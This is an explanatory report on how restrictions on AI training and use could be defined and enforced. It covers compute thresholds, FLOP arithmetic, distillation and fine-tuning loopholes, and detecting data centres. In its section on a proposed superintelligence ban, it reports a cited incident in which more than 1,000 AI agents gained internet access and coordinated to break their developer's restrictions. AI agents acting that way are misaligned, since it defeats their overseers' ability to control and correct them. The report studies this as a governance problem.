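# Enforcing restrictions on AI development and on the use of finished models

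## What has to be policed, and what enforcement requires

Restrictions on artificial intelligence limit either which AI models anyone may build or what people may do with a model once it exists. The European Union attaches legal duties to very large models, and the United States controls exports of the chips used to make them. Companies that sell access to a model publish lists of prohibited uses, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would hold one another to a maximum model size. How hard it is to enforce any of these rules against someone who would rather break them depends a good deal on physical facts about how models are made and how they spread.

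### How a model comes to exist, and how it reaches others

An AI model of the kind at issue here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run sets the weights. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips in a data centre process an enormous collection of text, images or other examples, and wherever the model's output is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisation that trains the original model is its developer.

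The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100 chip can realistically sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. Since data centres contain chips of different speeds, analysts often convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

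Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. It might turn a general model into one that reads X-rays well. Anyone who modifies a model that someone else trained is a downstream developer. A user runs the model without changing it. Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference.

A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it over a network without receiving the weights. The provider can read requests, refuse some of them, close an account, and correct a fault for every customer at once. It can also add safeguards (measures meant to stop the model from helping with forbidden uses), such as trained refusals or filters on inputs and outputs.

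Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. This gives small firms and researchers a model they could never afford to train, and lets them keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer permanently loses control of the model. Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from a hosting site deters casual users, but copies already stored elsewhere stay in circulation, and people who hold them can strip out the safeguards.

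Weights may also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A cheaper way to obtain much of the same value is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires no access to the weights, and researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models in this way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The NSA called the campaigns "industrial-scale". Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate,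 so it does not directly advance the state of the art, but it does make it harder to keep an existing capability in few hands.

### Rules about building and rules about using

A restriction on development applies before or during training, or sets conditions the developer must meet before release. Many such rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

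Other proposals concern what goes into the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that caps computer code at 5% of the training data and also caps the finished model's scores on tests of AI research ability. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) shows how a rule could combine several properties, for example by barring any model trained by trial and reward to write code, using more than X FLOP, from exceeding performance Y on tests Z. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that models must be tested before wide release for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The strictest proposals are outright bans. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a regime in which states prohibit every run above a threshold, gather all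 sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let people achieve more with less computation.

A restriction on use applies to the finished model. It may forbid a purpose, such as writing malware, or bar certain users or countries.

States restrict both AI development and the use of finished models. American export controls restrict development abroad by withholding chips, while the US export order of June 2026 applied to two models already released. Such measures can be short-lived. Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report large training runs from October 2023, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models before release by agreement with the developers. Treaties on the size of training runs exist only as proposals. Companies mostly restrict use, through a use policy (or acceptable use policy), the provider's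 or licensor's list of forbidden uses. Open-weight models can also carry conditions, as Meta's Llama models do in their licence.

Whether the law should target models or uses is disputed, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the dispute as largely about who bears the regulatory burden. Advocates of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without licences or extensive technical standards. Their opponents would put the duties on developers and leave everyone else free to apply the technology as they see fit. The number of parties to police also matters for enforcement. Only a handful of organisations can afford a leading training run, whereas Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, and a rule on use has to reach any of them who might break it.

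### From rule to penalty

Enforcing any rule takes five steps: define the breach, detect it, attribute it to someone, prove it, and impose a penalty. Enforcing a speed limit in Britain involves all five. The limit is defined by a number that any driver can read on a sign, such as 30 miles per hour. A roadside camera detects a car going faster and records its number plate, which identifies the registered keeper. The keeper may not have been driving, so attributing the offence requires a further step. Under the British government's *Speeding penalties*, a notice is sent within 14 days, and the recipient has 28 days to tell the police who was driving. Anyone who ignores it may have to go to court. The photograph and the measured speed serve as proof. The penalty is at least £100 and three penalty points, and a driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their licence.

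According to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers in free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. Speed limits are still useful, because most individual breaches do no harm and slowing drivers down saves lives even if many still speed. An AI rule against spam could also be useful if it were broken that often, but a rule meant to keep a means of mass killing out of everyone's hands could not, because a single breach might be enough to kill many people.

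AI also lacks several things that make traffic law easy to enforce. A training run has no equivalent of a number plate. Its size appears in the developer's own records, and Ansari observes that the European, American and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A customer whom one cloud company turns away can split the work among several others, perhaps in different countries, which makes it harder to trace. Violations are hard to prove because a beneficial run and a criminal one can use identical hardware and, as Shavit points out, differ at most in their code and data, which developers guard as trade secrets. A fine that would deter a listed company would have little effect on a foreign government.

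The party that checks compliance is called the verifier, and the party that must show it complied is called the prover. In Shavit's analysis, the prover is willing to cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so the consequences of refusing to answer matter. British traffic law requires a vehicle's keeper to reply to a letter asking who was driving. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could similarly treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that the other parties could presume it hides a worse one, as parties do in nuclear non-proliferation.

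### What changes once the model exists

Until training ends, an enforcer can look for a large concentration of hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that large-scale development needs physical machines, usually in big data centres, and that states can withhold chips, unlike ideas. Computing capacity is also measurable, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. During training, thousands of connected chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Shavit puts the link speed at 900 gigabytes a second for an H100, against 64 for a gaming card of the same period. Ordinary consumer hardware can in principle be used for this training, but it is slow and much more expensive.

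Most of these constraints don't apply to a finished model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to reveal a theft. Even an honest developer may struggle to account for every copy, because training spreads the weights over many chips and saves them repeatedly. Barnett therefore regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A state that had erased a dangerous model might have no way to convince a rival that it had done so.

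Shavit, whose scheme would have inspectors sample chips for traces of forbidden training, conceded in 2023 that once an illegal run has produced a model, its weights may "be copied undetectably" and people can run them on consumer chips. He thought society would still need laws against misuse, but that enforcing them exhaustively through hardware would mean surveillance of individuals' personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He proposed policing the creation of the most dangerous models instead, while admitting that small training runs and fine-tuning, which his scheme does not cover, can also do substantial harm.

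Models have grown since then, which helps the enforcer somewhat. A terabyte of weights is far more than a gaming card can hold, so running the largest open models at a useful speed takes a small cluster of high-end chips, and serving one to millions of customers takes a data centre. Some models also perform better when they compute longer on each question. Barnett notes that if a dangerous level of performance required enough of this extra inference, it might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. None of this helps against smaller models, or against a buyer who needs only one working copy.

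### Where opinion divides

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale training and deployment. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, but expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably. Barnett also believes restraint is possible if governments begin preparing now, for example by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if preparation starts only after a catastrophe, there may not be time to finish it.

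Sceptics expect gaps in oversight at every stage. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an early essay from AI as Normal Technology, bases its case partly on the point that requiring a licence does not by itself restrain malicious actors. Ansari supplies much of the technical evidence for the sceptics' view but does not treat the effort as hopeless. According to Ansari, the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature, and they might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware checks between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars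 to total impossibility.

Another objection is that strict enforcement might partly work but still do more harm than good by reducing privacy and openness and concentrating power. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue along these lines in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a government determined to keep capabilities scarce would have to license releases, restrict open weights and limit access even to hosted models, then tighten these controls with each advance. They would rather build resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find vulnerabilities in their own software. Baker and colleagues want verification to succeed, but they share part of this worry and call for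 guardrails against its abuse.

Both camps worry about cheaper training but draw opposite conclusions from it. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as a reason not to depend on a single chokepoint that one technical breakthrough could make useless. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well, which is the kind of expansion of state power that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

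## Writing a rule whose breach can be recognised

A rule on AI development has to specify which models or companies it covers, clearly enough for an inspector to tell whether a given case is included. Lawmakers want to cover dangerous models, but no one can measure a model's danger directly, so they choose something easier to observe that tends to go with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for a pragmatic compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and the things officials can measure. It notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into those the rule covers and those it doesn't. Four kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion: the computation used in training, the model's measured capability, the kind of data it was trained on, and the size of the company.

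### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector checking the amount of computation needs to know either how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, or how large the model is and how much data it processed. A developer knows these things roughly before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers this trigger because officials can quantify it and step in early. It also spares most of the industry, since the few companies capable of the largest runs carry them out only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The weakness is that computation is an input, and so an unreliable guide to what a model can do. A developer can use a great deal of it on a model that only transcribes speech, and a clever developer can get a lot of capability out of rather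 little.

Measured capability is closer to what the law is meant to control. The inspector needs access to the model, a set of tests and a pass mark. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability triggers in their own safety policies, promising stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches a defined capability. But testers can't measure a model until it is at least partly trained. The score also depends on how skilfully they question the model and which tools they let it use, so a low score may understate what it can do. Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, which is the main reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives for not relying on them alone.

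To enforce a rule about training data, an inspector has to see the training set and sort it. Executive Order 14110, the revoked American reporting rule, set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A file of DNA sequences is easy to recognise. Web data is much harder to sort because code, chemistry lessons and ordinary prose appear on the same pages. A cap on code, like the 5% cap mentioned earlier, would need a ruling on whether a programming tutorial counts. A rule about data also fails when a model acquires the unwanted skill from data outside the listed category.

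Company size is the easiest criterion to check, since auditors already examine the accounts. California's 2025 law SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. A revenue test alone would cover a supermarket chain and miss a start-up with billions from investors but hardly any sales. SB 53 therefore applies it only to developers whose models also exceed a compute threshold.

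### Counting the computation

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the training program uses every weight in about one multiplication and one addition to produce an output, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so

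C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula assumes that a model uses every weight to process every token. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N must be the number of active weights.

Parameter count alone would be a poor guide to training compute. In guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission (2025) compares a language model of 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, to one of 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the larger one took 7.5 × 10^22.

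The guidelines also allow a count based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one model, the Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours on H100s by a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector with access to the model and the data centre's logs could calculate the figure both ways and ask about any large difference.

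Developers may use either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. This makes a narrow breach hard to prove, though it matters little for safety because nothing special happens to a model at that threshold.

Deciding which computation to count towards a model is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 examples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments that taught only its staff something. More importantly, it may also leave out the training of any older model from which the new one was distilled.

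### Where the lines stand

Compute thresholds in existing laws and treaty proposals differ by a factor of up to 100,000. The treaty figures below come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examined eight proposals and found thresholds in four. The last column applies each rule's arithmetic to Llama 3.1-405B.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Consequence above it | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
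| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Documentation duties | Above |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | Above |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Below |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information, incident reports | Below |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal | 10^22 and 10^24 | Licensing or monitoring, then a ban | Banned |
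| Al Ramiah and colleagues' treaty proposal | 10^25 | Ban | Banned |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's treaty proposals | 10^25 and 10^27 | Licensing or monitoring, then a ban | Licensed or monitored |

The European line at 10^25 is somewhat flexible. The Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model over the line has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line. It can then argue that the model is weaker than the leaders, but it carries the burden of proof, and pointing to its safeguards doesn't help. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists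 the number of parameters and the size of the data set among the criteria for such a decision.

Scher and colleagues' 2025 proposal has the lowest limits. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about one thirty-eighth of what Llama 3.1-405B used, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. It would also require the registration and monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the training ban's threshold but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins. The cluster rule is thus set to cover machines that could carry out a supervised run.

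Such a low threshold covers people whom other regulators have deliberately left out. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10^22 for general-purpose models. The Commission then raised it to 10^23, explaining that its examples below that level were research models from universities and non-profit groups. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, many of those groups would need a licence or a monitor. Whether that burden is acceptable depends on how much harm one expects from a model of that size, now or after several more years of progress.

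### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as the largest training runs grow. Ansari puts the doubling time for leading systems' training compute at about six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models will soon cover many ordinary products. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10^26.

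Meanwhile, the compute needed for the same capability falls. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. That is a ninth of California's threshold, and a year later the requirement would fall below the European threshold as well. Tripling is the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites. At the fast end, a factor of 60 a year, the capability would need only 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years. Even the ban at 10^24 would no longer cover it after a little over four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast one.

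The purpose of the rule determines which of the two effects matters. A government that wants to supervise whichever models are the most advanced can let the threshold rise with the size of the largest runs. The European definition works this way, and the Commission says it does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. A government that wants to keep one particular capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, out of everyone's hands has to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Each reduction brings more developers under the rule, and these have smaller budgets and less conspicuous hardware.

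The AI Act lets the Commission change its thresholds and add other benchmarks without a new act of parliament. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model trained with enough computation to be expected to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. That definition would not have become outdated, but applying it would have meant testing new models against old ones, which loses the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a more practical compromise, in which regulators keep the compute threshold and periodically use capability tests to decide where to set it.

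### Capability that the count misses

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else carried out. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training computation, and they estimate that the saving could be up to about a factor of ten. They recommend that regulators allow for such a saving when they compare a distilled model with the threshold. If regulators assumed a tenfold saving, a model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to distil would count as 2 × 10^25 and fall under the European presumption. The inspector would first have to establish that distillation took place, which may be difficult if the developer took a stronger model's outputs without permission. Assuming the maximum saving for every distilled model would also overstate what many of them can do. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a related technique,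 which enlarges a small trained model and continues the training, saves between 20% and 76% of training computation.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, causes a different problem, because the standard formula can undercount the computation it uses. The model produces many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights in favour of the successful ones. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from only one. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so the ten answers take 20N for each token kept. Training on that token adds 6N, for a total of 26N, more than four times the 6N that the standard formula gives if D includes only the tokens kept. Under the Commission's rule on discarded data, the extra computation would count. But an inspector with only the parameter count and the size of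 the final data set would miss most of it, and would need the hardware logs.

Extra inference can also take the place of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation for inference can make up for training with about a hundredth of the computation. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if someone paid for the extra inference on every question. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would include inference in the calculation. This is difficult because the amount varies between users and tasks, and much of it happens after the developer has to know whether the rule applies, whereas training ends with a total that the developer can report. *Beyond Training* treats training thresholds as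 a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable, which seems about right, and leaves what happens after training to other rules.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Most models in circulation are modified versions of other models. At the end of 2024, the hosting site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 versions of Llama. Treating every modified model as a new product would overwhelm the regulator, but if the rule ignored modification altogether, a developer could build a powerful model in stages.

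Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer trains its model further, the result is legally the same model and the new computation adds to the old total. If someone else modifies the model, that downstream developer is responsible for a new model only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that exceeds this threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

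One third of the original training compute is a high trigger. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens used 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the trigger is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens, roughly ten thousand books of text, takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the trigger. A downstream developer would need about five trillion tokens to reach the trigger, which would cost about $2 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP.

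Pistillo and Villalobos want a lower line for a slightly different purpose, to decide when fine-tuning should count towards a threshold like the American one. They derive it from published measurements of how a model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so an improvement must reach about 2% before one can be confident it is real. In the relationship they use, error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original computation. They round the additional 14.4% up to 15% and would add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, so that splitting the work would make no difference. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 15% is about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

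Pistillo and Villalobos say that ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, which would keep it well below both lines. But some changes that matter would also fall below them. One method they mention greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computation, and removing a model's safeguards doesn't need a large training run either. A share of the original computation can indicate when a company has in effect built a new general-purpose model, but it is a poor guide to whether a small modification has made an old one more dangerous.

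### Proposals for closing the gaps

The simplest repair is to count compute cumulatively, adding every stage of training to one total. European law already uses the word "cumulative", and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The vetoed SB 1047 would have counted it only for models already above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have started with a model at 10^25 FLOP and added a great deal of fine-tuning without being covered. Pistillo and Villalobos object to counting every operation, because regulators can't follow tens of thousands of minor modifications. Their 15% rule is meant to keep the total cumulative but manageable.

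Others would rather test capabilities directly. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether cost and computation should decide who is regulated, rather than a system's actual risks. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a compute threshold encourages developers to optimise models to stay beneath it without making them any less dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a threshold used alone. But developers can also game capability tests, which require skilled staff and access to the model. Using computation to decide which models must be tested limits that work to a small number of developers, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

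A third proposal would place duties on companies. Once a company qualified, it would have to manage the risks of all its advanced work, including models it uses only internally, and the inspector would no longer have to settle where one model ends and the next begins. The company would still be covered if it distilled new models from its older ones or shifted spending to inference. But deciding which companies qualify raises the earlier problem with revenue again, and a company might move risky work into a separate firm unless the law counted affiliates, as SB 53 does. Duties on large companies also would not cover a small group that modifies a downloaded model. They would work best in addition to compute thresholds, applied to the few organisations that train the most advanced models year after year.

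### The "precursor" traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 shows how difficult it can be to write a capability trigger. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the first test lower, at matching or exceeding human performance across "a broad range" of domains. A system that equalled people in many fields but surpassed them in few would meet the earlier version of that test but not the later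 one.

Under either wording, an inspector might find nothing to act on until a superintelligent system existed, when it could be too late to control it. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

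The bill's sponsors cite a recent incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour this. Casar says no other industry is allowed to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, but gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

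These reasons for acting early don't settle what an inspector should measure. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason says one could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use, and because it also forbids possession, it would presumably apply to anyone with a downloaded copy of a model that has one of the traits.

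Deceiving humans is an even less definite trait. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a workable rule would have to specify whether that counts or whether the model must deceive people without being told to, and if so, how often and in which tests. Weapons assistance is easier to measure, because testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model, but someone still has to decide how much improvement is too much. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish such tests and pass marks and revise them as models change. Developers would then know what the law required, though a system might pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the department had not foreseen.

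The bill's temporary pause is much easier to apply. It covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and would last until the department had its staff and rules in place. An inspector with reliable parameter and token counts could quickly determine that Llama 3.1-405B is covered. Getting reliable counts from a developer that would prefer to hide them is much harder, and the first step is finding out where the chips are.

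## Finding the chips and the data centres

Anyone who buys and runs enough chips to train a leading model leaves traces. Few companies make such chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, so the records of a handful of firms would cover most of the world's supply. Each sale creates invoices, payments and shipping papers. Running chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof of the data centre or next to it, where satellites can photograph it.

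Larger sites are easier to find. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but it needs nearly 1.5 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, using the allowances in *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI tracks data centres. The 10,000 H100s that can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month therefore need roughly 15 megawatts. A single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 147 megawatts. An enforcer can therefore easily find the sites that produce the most advanced models, but a site just large enough to train a model that crosses the European threshold is much harder to find.

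*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten detection methods into three classes by whose cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, electricity data, customs and financial records, and informants without the suspected country's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers require that consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips require chip makers to change their products. States have used most methods in the first two classes for decades to police other agreements, but the hardware methods still need research.

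### Satellites, electricity and paper trails

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with visible fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, building permits or images of freshly cleared land. They then count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

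IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment itself can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same capacity.

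In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that value. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the group had tuned it on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

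Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, but they miss a good deal. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites under 100 megawatts get less news coverage and are easier to overlook, and even a perfect image doesn't show who rents the machines. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often public. A government with its own satellites and spies should be able to find a larger share.

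Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for finding disguised data centres, since the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a finished building is operating, but drones have to get close, and few states would allow a rival to fly them there.

Electricity data can come from a utility, from meters that an agreement requires, or from espionage. An analyst who knows how much energy a site consumed can estimate how many operations its chips could have performed. Economists have similarly questioned China's official growth figures when electricity consumption grew too slowly to fit them. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A site drawing 15 megawatts could be a factory or an ordinary data centre, and a site with its own power plant may not appear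 in grid data at all.

Customs records show chips crossing borders. Wasil and colleagues would treat it as a sign of a violation if a region imported far more chips than its declared data centres need. The enforcer needs honest declarations from traders and help from the customs services along the route. In a similar American programme for arms sales, Blue Lantern, officials check the buyer before granting a licence, before shipment and again after delivery. Customs data can't show chips that a country makes for itself or already has.

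Banks can also help by reporting unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they now report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one report of suspected laundering led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Bank reporting works best against private buyers who need ordinary banks. Outsiders can see little when a state pays its own suppliers through its own banks, and front companies can obscure who is paying.

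### What outsiders established about Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's large data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) summarise it in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In commercial satellite images, the buildings in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, too little cooling for dense racks of AI chips, so the analysts excluded them. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had dense rooftop cooling, and the analysts used a cooling model to estimate their combined IT power at 286 megawatts.

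The analysts also looked for signs that the buildings were in use, and found them at three of the four. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", caused by movement during the exposure.

The analysts converted power to chips using estimates of which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000 (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

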